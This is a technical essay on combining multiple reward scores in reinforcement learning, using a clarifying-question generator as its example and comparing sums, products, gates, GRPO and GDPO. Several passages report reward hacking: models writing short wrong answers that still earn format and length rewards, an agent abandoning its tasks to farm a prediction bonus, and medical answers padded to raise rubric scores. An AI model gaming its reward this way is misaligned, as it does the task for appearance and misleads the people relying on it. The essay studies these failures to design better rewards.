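If the scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the reward zero. Nonzero scores can still offset each other by ratio, so halving one cancels out doubling another. A given increase raises the product most when it is made to the lowest score. Raising A's answerability from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.073 to its product, while raising one of its other scores from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.024. Either change would add 0.025 to an equal-weight sum. Products shrink as developers add checks, since four scores of 0.7 give 0.24 and eight give 0.06. Taking the fourth root of a product of four scores returns it to the scale of the individual scores without changing how the questions rank.

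The minimum allows no compensation at all:

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i s_i$$

The drawback of using the minimum score is that raising any other score does not increase the reward. A set with scores of 1, 1, 0.3 and 1 gets 0.3, the same as set A.

A gate withholds the reward unless certain scores reach a threshold t:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} \sum_i w_i s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge t \text{ for every gated score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

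High scores on other checks can't make up for a score below the threshold t. Above the threshold, scores trade off as they do in a sum. The reward also jumps at the threshold. With t at 0.5, a set with an answerability of 0.49 loses its whole reward, while a set with 0.50 loses none of it.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
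| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gate of 0.5 on every score, then equal-weight sum | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

A gate can have more than one condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some rubric criteria as essential and sets the reward to zero if any of them scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If answerability were the only essential criterion, A and C would get zero and B would keep its 0.70. If all four criteria were essential, B would also get zero, because it only partly meets each one.

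### Easy scores and hard scores

A weighted sum gives some very different outputs the same reward, and training tends to move toward whichever is easiest to produce. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

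On three sets of test problems, this model's average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training. But the same reward raised the accuracy of a weaker 7-billion-parameter model from 8.5% to 15.9%, so a sum doesn't always lower accuracy. Yuan and colleagues did better by shifting weight during training toward scores that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, the two models reached 60.7% and 18.6%, although the first followed the required format 70.2% of the time instead of 94.4%.

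*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem mathematically in a simplified setting where a model pursues either a hard main reward or an easy secondary one. In one example, a model that pursues the main reward earns it 91% of the time and the secondary reward 10% of the time. A model that pursues the secondary reward always earns it, and earns the main reward 10% of the time. The sum of the two rewards averages 1.01 for the first behavior and 1.10 for the second, so training on the sum favors the second even though it usually fails at the main task.

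The general formula for the easy behavior's lead is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

Here f gives the combined reward for success or failure on each of the two rewards, η is the chance of earning both, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both. In the example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the lead is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Li and colleagues proved that if a rule treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none, the average GRPO update leads to the easy behavior from any starting point.

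Products and minimums avoid this result because success on one reward alone earns nothing, so the lead is zero. In this setting they don't favor the main task either, since both behaviors earn both rewards 10% of the time. A gate that counts the secondary reward only when the model has earned the main one does favor the main task. The averages become 1.01 for pursuing the main reward and 0.20 for pursuing the secondary one. In an experiment with rewards for correct and short answers, a model trained with such a gate solved 58.1% of problems within four tries, compared with 22.0% for one trained on the sum.

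Some scores are probably easier to earn than others for question sets too. A generator can avoid redundancy by asking about anything the report doesn't mention, but to score well on answerability it has to predict what the user knows.

### CLARITI's staged gates

CLARITI combines two gates with an equal-weight sum. The judge scores each set for non-redundancy and then for diversity. A set that scores below 0.5 on either goes no further. If it passes both, the judge scores its answerability and relevance, and the final reward is

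$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The main text mentions a threshold at every stage, but the paper gives values only for the first two. Without thresholds on answerability and relevance, sets A and C pass both gates and get 0.75, more than B.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed each stage to catch a failure that the earlier ones miss.

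| Stage | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-redundancy | Turning a stated fact into a question | Asking for the exit code that the report gives |
| 2. Diversity | Reusing questions that score well on any report | A broad request for version numbers |
| 3. Answerability | Asking specific questions about internals the user can't observe | The execution order of the middleware stack |
| 4. Relevance | Asking about less useful kinds of information | Questions about external references |

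The first gate, non-redundancy, keeps redundant questions from inflating the answerability score. The second, diversity, keeps the generator from doing well on answerability with stock questions that suit many reports. These are good reasons to have both gates, but they don't justify a particular order. If a rejected set earns nothing, swapping the gates would leave every reward unchanged, because a set has to pass both, and would affect only the amount of computation. A full evaluation takes six judge calls, while a set that fails the first gate takes two.

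The order of the stages matters if a rejected set keeps the credit it earned earlier, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. According to the main text, a set that fails a stage receives "zero reward". According to the appendix, it receives "zero reward in subsequent stages", which suggests that it keeps its earlier credit. A set with a non-redundancy of 1 and a diversity of 0.33 would earn 0 under the first rule and 0.33 under the second. This matters for GRPO because a group in which every set fails would have identical rewards under the first rule but usually not under the second.

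The published training curve doesn't settle the question. The average reward started at about 0.2, when most sets were failing the first gate. If the sets that passed averaged 0.65, about 31% of sets were passing under the first rule, or about 23% under the second, and both figures are plausible.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) more gradually handles criteria that depend on each other. It builds a graph of the dependencies, adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on, and adds up the results. A bug question that is probably redundant could lose most of its answerability credit without affecting the rest of the set.

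### Scoring the set or scoring each question

CLARITI's gates apply to whole sets, so they can reject good questions along with bad ones. Suppose a set contains two redundant questions and Q2, the useful request for a stack trace. Its non-redundancy score is 0.33, so Q2 gets no credit. Adding another useful question raises the score to 0.5, and the whole set passes, including the redundant questions. A gate on each question would withhold credit only from the redundant ones.

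Bad questions can also earn a lot in a set that passes. All four scores are averages over the questions in the set, so the final reward is an average too, and each question contributes its own credit. With the category weights from the paper's appendix, the credits are as follows:

| Question | New | Distinct | Answerable | Category weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, about the error (Q2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
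| Useful, about external references | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Redundant, about the error (Q1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Unanswerable, about the error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Unanswerable, about implementation (Q3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Generic (Q4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A redundant question about the error earns three-quarters as much as a perfect question, and almost as much as a useful one about external references. As a result, a set with no useful questions can score higher than a set with one. Suppose a set contains requests for the exit code and the name of the operation that fails, both of which are in the CSV report, and two different questions about program internals that the user can't see. This set scores 0.5 for non-redundancy, 1 for diversity, 0.5 for answerability and 0.8 for relevance, for a reward of 0.70. The set containing Q1 to Q4 scores 0.75, 0.75,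 0.5 and 0.65, for a reward of 0.66, although it includes the useful request for the stack trace.

Changing the rule for combining the four set scores doesn't fix this:

| Rule | No useful question | One useful question |
|---|---|---|
| CLARITI's gates and average | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gate of 0.5 on all four set scores, then average | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Product of the set scores | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Minimum of the set scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |
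| Product for each question, then average | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule ranks the useful set first. The others use scores for the whole set, which measure how many questions are new and how many are answerable, but not how many are both. In the first set, half the questions are answerable and the other half are new, so no question is both. Multiplying each question's scores before averaging accounts for this. These figures come from applying the formulas to invented sets, so they show which behavior each rule favors, not what a trained model would do.

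Roy Dipta and colleagues multiply scores for each question in their claim-checking system, because in a sum the model could make up for one failed criterion by raising the others:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{a_1 t_1 c_1 + a_2 t_2 c_2 + \dots + a_n t_n c_n}{n}$$

The first factor, aᵢ, is 1 if the document fully answers question i, and 0 otherwise. The second, tᵢ, measures whether the question is atomic, meaning it covers a single part of the claim. It is the share of five yes/no conditions that the question meets, such as having one focus and naming something specific in the claim. The third, cᵢ, measures whether the model's answer to the question is faithful to the document. Suppose one question scores 1, 0.8 and 1, and another scores 1, 1 and 0 because the model answered it wrongly. Their products are 0.8 and 0, which average to 0.4 for the set. Averaging the factors instead would give the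 two questions 0.93 and 0.67, and the set 0.8.

If the model replies "I don't know", the formula leaves out the third factor. This avoids penalizing honest uncertainty, but it also means that when the document does answer the question, "I don't know" scores as high as a correct answer and higher than a wrong one. Other rewards limit this loophole, since the judge still has to reach the right verdict from the model's answers.

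The full reward is a plain sum of this product and six other parts, so high scores on the other parts can still make up for a low product. If every question in a set fails one of the three criteria, the set loses at most one point and can still earn points for format, the right verdict and the number of questions. In tests that left out one part at a time, removing the product lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on familiar datasets and 2.0 points on unfamiliar ones. The product therefore seems to help, but Roy Dipta and colleagues did not compare it with a sum of the same three factors, so the benefit may come from the criteria and not from multiplying them.

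### Missing facts and empty sets

None of CLARITI's scores measures coverage, the share of the missing information that a set of questions would recover. A set that asks only for the stack trace gets a perfect 1.0, even if the CSV report also lacks a version number and the steps to reproduce the bug. A developer who has a list of the missing facts could add a coverage score, such as the fraction of those facts that the questions would recover, which would be 0.33 for this set.

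The formulas are also undefined when the model asks no questions, because they divide by the number of questions. This can happen because CLARITI's prompt asks for questions "if any". The trained model asked nothing about the Matplotlib bug for which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that this restraint is a by-product of the staged rewards.

That explanation depends on the reward for an empty set, which the paper doesn't give. If it is zero, asking nothing is never better than asking something, because any set that passes both gates earns at least 0.25 and a rejected set earns no less than zero. The generator would learn to ask nothing only if an empty set earned more than the expected reward for asking questions. A developer could set the reward for an empty set to 0.8, for example, which would discourage questions about the CSV bug unless their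 expected average credit was above 0.8. But that would also reward silence too much on reports where a useful question is hard to find.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A score's influence on the total depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. In CLARITI, making one more question answerable in a set of N raises the answerability score by 1/N. Replacing a question from the least valuable category with one from the most valuable raises the relevance score by 0.77/N under the weights in the appendix, but by only 0.275/N under those in the main text. Under the main-text weights, relevance has about a quarter of the influence of answerability, although each counts for 25% of the reward.

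The judge's confidence can have a similar effect. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probable the judge considers "yes" than "no". For each criterion k, they measured the gap between the average score of responses that meet it and the average score of those that don't:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[s_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[s_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

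The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by this gap. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. A response that meets only the first two scores 0.4/3, or about 0.13, more than one that meets none. A response that meets only the third scores 0.8/3, or about 0.27, more. The second response ranks higher although it meets fewer criteria, only because the judge is more decisive about the third.

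The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every gap is the same. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. For each criterion, they subtracted the average score of responses that don't meet it from each score, then divided by the gap. They then measured how often the total reward correctly ranked a whole group of responses by the number of criteria met.

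| Judge and test set | Original scores | Equal gaps | Pass/fail scores | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 31.4% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 2.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 62.8% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 42.1% |

Equalizing the gaps made the ranking worse in all four cases. A small gap usually means that a criterion is hard for the judge to assess. Dividing by that gap enlarges the random errors along with the gap itself, so the least reliable criterion ends up with the largest errors. If a score is typically off by 0.1, dividing by a gap of 0.8 turns that error into 0.125, but dividing by 0.2 turns it into 0.5.

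Turning each score into a pass or fail hurt results even more, mostly because many responses then tied. CLARITI's judge also makes yes/no decisions, so a set of three questions can have a non-redundancy score of only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Several of the eight rollouts for a bug report will therefore often have the same score. The relevance weights break some of these ties, and more could be broken if the judge also gave a confidence score for each question.

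The last column shows the method that Fan and colleagues recommend. They find a typical low score and a typical high score in each group of responses, then clip every score to that range before averaging. This prevents one extreme score from outweighing several ordinary ones, while keeping differences within the range. In GRPO training on writing tasks, a model rewarded with clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one rewarded with the original scores and 43.3 before training. CLARITI's scores already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping would probably change little unless the judge started to report its confidence.

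Weighting the scores by importance did not reliably help either. Using the weights supplied with PointRubric instead of equal weights improved the ranking in four of ten comparisons, worsened it in four and left it unchanged in two.

### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules prevent compensation, but they also let a single mistake by the judge cancel a good question's reward. Suppose each of four checks passes a good question 90% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that it passes all four is

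$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

Multiplying each question's scores would therefore give a good question zero about a third of the time. Averaging them would give it an expected score of 0.9, since each mistake removes only a quarter of the credit.

The product's strictness also has a benefit under the same assumptions. Suppose a question fails one criterion and the relevant check misses such faults 10% of the time. The question would pass all four checks only about 7% of the time, but its expected reward under an average would still be 0.7. The expected difference between the good and the faulty question is 0.58 with a product and 0.2 with an average. Individual rewards also vary more with a product, but in this example the wider gap outweighs the extra variation, so telling the two questions apart would take somewhat fewer rollouts.

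In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because CLARITI uses one judge for all four checks, and a vague question could lead it to err on each one. If all four checks wrongly rejected the same good questions, 90% of good questions would pass, rather than 66%. But the rejected questions would then tend to be of the same kind, and the generator could learn to avoid a useful kind of question.

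CLARITI's gates tolerate the judge's mistakes better than a per-question product does because only half the questions in a set have to pass. With four good questions and a 10% error rate, a gate would reject the set only if the judge were wrong about at least three of them, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Each gate would wrongly reject a set with one good question 10% of the time, and at least one of the two gates would do so 19% of the time. The gates therefore favor asking several questions even though the reward doesn't measure coverage, which may be part of why the trained model asks three on average.

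## How does the training algorithm respond to weights and gates?

GRPO compares each rollout's combined reward with those of other rollouts for the same input before it updates the generator. This comparison can erase a reward difference the developer intended, or enlarge one that was meant to stay small. The same weights and gates can therefore have different effects on training, depending on how the algorithm computes advantages.

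### Lost distinctions

Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass/fail checks. If the first rollout passes neither check and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the wider gap. (These figures, from Liu and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The other calculations here use the population version.)

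Liu and colleagues designed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) to keep such differences. It computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them, using weights if the developer wants them:

$$A_k^{(i)} = \frac{r_k^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i)}$$

Here $r_k^{(i)}$ is the score of rollout i on check k, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rollouts for one input. A second step rescales the sums over the whole batch, which contains many inputs:

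$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{A^{(i)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Some training runs failed to converge without it. Before that step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

GDPO can also give different advantages to rollouts with equal total rewards, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves for the general case. If two of four rollouts pass only an easy check, one passes only a hard check and one passes neither, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives 0.42 to the two that passed the easy check and 0.73 to the one that passed the hard check, because it scales each reward by its own standard deviation, which gives a rarer success more weight.

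GDPO doesn't separate all of them, though. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two rollouts pass only the first check and a third passes only the second. Their formula gives all three an advantage of zero, although they write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages here. The first check contributes 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, the second contributes −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and the two cancel. This happens whenever two pass/fail checks have equal weight and every rollout passes exactly one of them.

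GDPO preserves more information about the scores than GRPO, but it doesn't prevent high scores on some checks from making up for a low score on another. Suppose sets A, B and C from the previous section are three rollouts for one bug report. GRPO on the equal-weight sum gives them advantages of 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. GDPO gives them 0.69, −2.73 and 2.05, so it reinforces C most, although the user can't answer any of C's questions. Non-redundancy, diversity and relevance all favor C, and after normalization they together outweigh answerability.

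Only part of this critique applies to CLARITI. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a "mean baseline" for advantages, which most likely means they subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that case, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, so the two groups still get different advantages. Question sets with equal totals still get equal advantages, even if their scores on the separate checks differ.

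### Does GDPO train better models?

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored how correct the call was. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and averaged the results on a public benchmark.

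| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The failure in the third row is worrying for CLARITI, which probably also skips the division by the standard deviation. The likely cause is the difference in scale, since correctness could vary by six points and format by only one. The division enlarges a format difference in any group where the correctness scores are nearly tied. Without it, those groups have little influence compared with groups that differ widely in correctness. CLARITI's four scores are closer in scale, since they all lie between 0 and 1 and have equal weights. The exception is relevance, which can't exceed 0.34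 under the main-text weights, so it would be the score the model is most likely to fail to learn.

Differences in reward scale also complicate the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. GDPO gives the two rewards similar influence whatever their ranges, so some of its gain may come from this reweighting rather than from preserving distinctions. Training GRPO with the correctness reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would have shown how much. The reweighting can't explain all of the gain, because GDPO also did better in mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training with either.

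Results from other groups are mixed. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models with seven rewards to write programs. For the three smallest models, average scores under GRPO and GDPO differed by less than 0.2 points. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored 1.6 points higher. The paper's own method beat GDPO by 1.0 to 2.6 points at every size. It adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, so rollouts with equal totals still get equal advantages. GRPO's failure to distinguish between such rollouts therefore probably did not limit its performance on that task.

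*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) found GDPO 2% more accurate than GRPO on average for questions about images. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that none of four GDPO versions beat a single gated reward. It concludes that normalizing every reward separately diluted the signal for correct answers. But one of the four runs exceeded its memory and another was unstable or crashed, so faulty implementations may be partly to blame. GDPO seems to help modestly on some tasks and not at all on others, but these comparisons did not involve clarifying questions.

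### Lowering a weight or adding a gate

In their main mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of AIME problems and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, so they tried two ways of making length matter less. They lowered its weight, and they also added a gate that pays for length only when the answer is correct. These are the AIME results with GDPO:

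| Weight on length | Accuracy, no gate | Too long, no gate | Accuracy, with gate | Too long, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behavior. Adding the gate at full weight raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, though it also led to more long answers. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few points could be noise, but average accuracy over five test sets also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

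A hypothetical group of 16 rollouts shows how the gate changes training. Eight answers are correct, but one of them is too long, and the eight wrong answers are all short. The GDPO figures are the sums before the batch step.

| Rollout | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, with gate | GDPO, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (7) | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Correct but too long (1) | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
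| Wrong but short (8) | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

Without a gate, GRPO discourages the long correct answer exactly as much as a short wrong one. GDPO discourages it almost four times as much, because only one rollout in 16 breaks the limit and a rare failure stands out as much as a rare success. That may be why GDPO produced so few long answers. With the gate, both methods slightly encourage the long correct answer and clearly discourage the wrong ones.

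The example also suggests why small cuts in the weight had so little effect. At a weight of 0.5, GDPO gives the long correct answer an advantage of −0.94 and a short wrong one −0.87, so length still cancels the benefit of being right. The long correct answer gets a positive advantage, 0.03, only when the weight falls to 0.25, which was also the first weight in the experiment at which long answers became noticeably more common.

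Liu and colleagues add that weights work more predictably once the gate is in place. Their GRPO results support this, since the share of long answers on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. But under GDPO, nearly all of the change came with the first of three cuts.

A gate doesn't remove every conflict between rewards. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward in the same way and then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. On Taco, one of four test sets, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0% under GDPO, but the share of test cases passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

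### Which reward should depend on which?

CLARITI reverses the order used in the mathematics experiment, where the easy reward depends on the hard one. A question set has to pass the checks for non-redundancy and diversity, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider simpler, before it can receive any reward for answerability or relevance.

Making the easy reward depend on the hard one keeps a model from earning the easy reward while neglecting the main task. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that writes search queries. The model earns an extra 0.1 for averaging more than two queries per step, but only if its final answer shares at least one word with the correct one. Otherwise it could earn the bonus by searching for anything. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives another reason to do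 this. When wrong answers also earned or lost reward according to their length, training kept shortening the model's reasoning until it hardly reasoned at all.

CLARITI instead orders its checks to keep redundant questions from inflating the answerability score. This order also lets a weak generator start with something it can learn.

If an easy reward depends on a hard one that the model almost never earns, the model learns neither. Reversing the order means the model can stop at the easy reward. For example, Set C passes both of CLARITI's gates and scores 0.75, even though none of its questions are answerable.

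A developer could use both orders in one reward by keeping CLARITI's non-redundancy gate and giving relevance credit only to answerable questions. If answerable and unanswerable questions in each set are equally likely to be relevant, the relevance score falls from 0.9 to 0.27 for set A, from 0.7 to 0.49 for B and from 1 to 0 for C. The average rewards become 0.59 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.50 for C, a sensible ranking with B first and C last.

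Developers should measure which reward is easy, because intuition can be wrong. *SAW* (2026) found that when GRPO trained a model on the same kind of tool-calling task, the correctness reward leveled off early while the format reward kept changing, even though format sounds easier than correctness.

### When every rollout fails

Gates create a further problem for GRPO. Suppose a question set has a 10% chance of passing a gate and every failed set earns zero. The chance that all eight rollouts for a bug report fail is

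$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

In 43% of groups, writing and judging eight question sets would then give the generator no training signal. At a pass rate of 30%, this would happen in only 6% of groups.

An average pass rate can hide how many groups contain no passing set. If failed sets earn nothing, an estimated 31% of CLARITI's sets were passing early in training, as calculated in the previous section. If every report had that pass rate, all eight sets in a group would fail only 5% of the time. But if half the reports had a pass rate of 5% and the other half 57%, the average would still be 31%, and a third of all groups would contain no passing set. Most of these wasted groups would come from the reports that the generator handles worst.

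When one set in eight passes, dividing by the standard deviation makes it count for more. If the passing set earns 0.65 and the others zero, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.57 without it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which is larger for inputs whose rewards vary little. A method that only subtracts the mean loses this adaptation. Because its advantages are smaller, the penalty for drifting from the reference model also has more relative influence. CLARITI's coefficient for that penalty is 0.05, compared with 0.001 in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs.

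### Partial credit

The most direct remedy is to give failed rollouts different rewards. In the programming experiment, Hu and colleagues gave a program 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without an error and 0.60 for passing every test. Each step requires the one before, so a model that never passes all the tests can still learn to write programs that run.

CLARITI may already work this way, depending on whether rejected sets keep the credit they have earned. If rejected sets do keep it, a set with a non-redundancy score of 0.33 gets 0.08 and a set with only redundant questions gets zero. The generator can then learn to ask fewer redundant questions even when no set passes.

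Even a small reward can have a large effect on training. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives each answer a main reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority, which may be wrong, and −1 if it doesn't. It then adds a bonus between −0.05 and 0.05, which is too small to lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. But when every answer agrees, only the bonuses differ, and GRPO turns those small differences into full-sized advantages when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

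In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and nothing for failure. Wang added a small bonus, scaled by 0.1, for improving from one step to the next at predicting what the agent would see. In groups where every attempt failed, GRPO's division enlarged the bonus until it determined the update. The agent learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so it made perfect predictions but completed almost no tasks. Shrinking the bonus tenfold made no difference, because the division cancels its weight.

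| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with bonus | 1.0% |
| With bonus, subtracting the mean only | 51.6% |
| With bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| With bonus, normalizing each reward separately as GDPO does | 31.2% |

Most of these figures come from one training run each, but the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept this bonus and the ordinary division. Normalizing separately prevented the collapse but still did worse than leaving the bonus out.

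Removing the division rescued Wang's agent but left the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment unable to learn the output format. These results are compatible because the division amplifies whatever still varies when the main reward is tied. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, this was the output format, which the developers wanted the model to learn. In Wang's game, it was predictability, which the agent could raise by giving up on the task. Partial credit is therefore safest when it measures progress toward passing the gate. CLARITI's non-redundancy score does this, since a rejected set scores higher only if a smaller share of its questions are redundant. A small bonus for polite wording would not measure that progress, and in groups where every set failed, GRPO could end up teaching mainly polite wording.

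### Resampling, warm-up and moving thresholds

Developers can replace the groups that contain no signal instead of rewarding failures. Liu and colleagues used this method, called dynamic sampling, in their mathematics runs. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapted it to two rewards, one for correct answers and one for speed, measured in tokens produced per step. They keep a problem only if at least one of its 32 rollouts is correct and the speeds differ by a minimum amount. Otherwise they discard it and draw another. Without the first condition, a group of wrong answers would only train the model to produce wrong answers faster. In their test on school mathematics problems, training without this filter was slower and eventually collapsed.

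For CLARITI, the equivalent rule would be to keep a bug report only if at least one question set passes both gates. At a pass rate of 10%, the generator would need to try about 1.75 reports for each one kept. The extra computation seems manageable, since most of the extra sets would fail the first gate and take only two judge calls each. However, the generator would rarely learn from the reports where it fails most often. Sampling 16 sets per report instead of eight would keep more of those reports, since the chance that every set fails drops from 43% to 19%, but it would double the work for every report.

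Supervised warm-up raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 remove information from real bug reports and turn each gap into a question, so their 3,000 training examples should rarely have asked for facts still in the report. Even so, the model often asked for such facts after the warm-up, and most of its early question sets failed the first gate. The model seems to have learned the form of good questions more than the habit of checking the report before asking.

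Developers can also start with a loose requirement and tighten it. Chen and colleagues penalize the length of their model's notes about an image, and they raise the penalty from zero during the first part of training so that the model learns to write useful notes before it has to shorten them. A gate's threshold could rise in the same way. Suppose a generator writes four questions per set and each has a 15% chance of being non-redundant. A threshold of 0.5 requires at least two non-redundant questions, so 11% of sets pass and 40% of eight-rollout groups are wasted because every set fails. A threshold of 0.25 requires only one, so 48% of sets pass and fewer than 1% of groups are wasted.

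But a looser gate admits some of the redundant sets it was meant to reject. With a threshold of 0.25, a set with one useful question and three redundant ones would pass and get a perfect score for answerability, because the complete report answers all four. The generator might learn to rely on redundant questions before the threshold rises. Letting rejected sets keep their non-redundancy credit avoids this risk, because those sets still get no credit for answerability. It therefore seems the better first choice for CLARITI.

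## Do gates stop a model from trading one requirement against another?

The closest controlled tests of gates use models that write answers rather than questions. A judge marks each answer against a rubric that may have 30 criteria, and a model can raise its score just by writing more. That shouldn't work with CLARITI, which averages its scores over the questions in a set. But both methods add criteria together, so a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

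### Higher scores, worse medical advice

The most thorough of these studies is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO with the usual weighted sum as the reward. They then gave the answers two scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each case, the kind that training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practicing physicians wrote and training never used. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

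Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

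The incentive was measurable before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and rewording an answer changed it by about as much. A developer could run the same test on CLARITI's reward by replacing the request for a stack trace with a question about the cache manager's internals. With the weights in the paper's appendix, the credit for that question would fall only from 1.00 to 0.65.

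### Ruling out other causes

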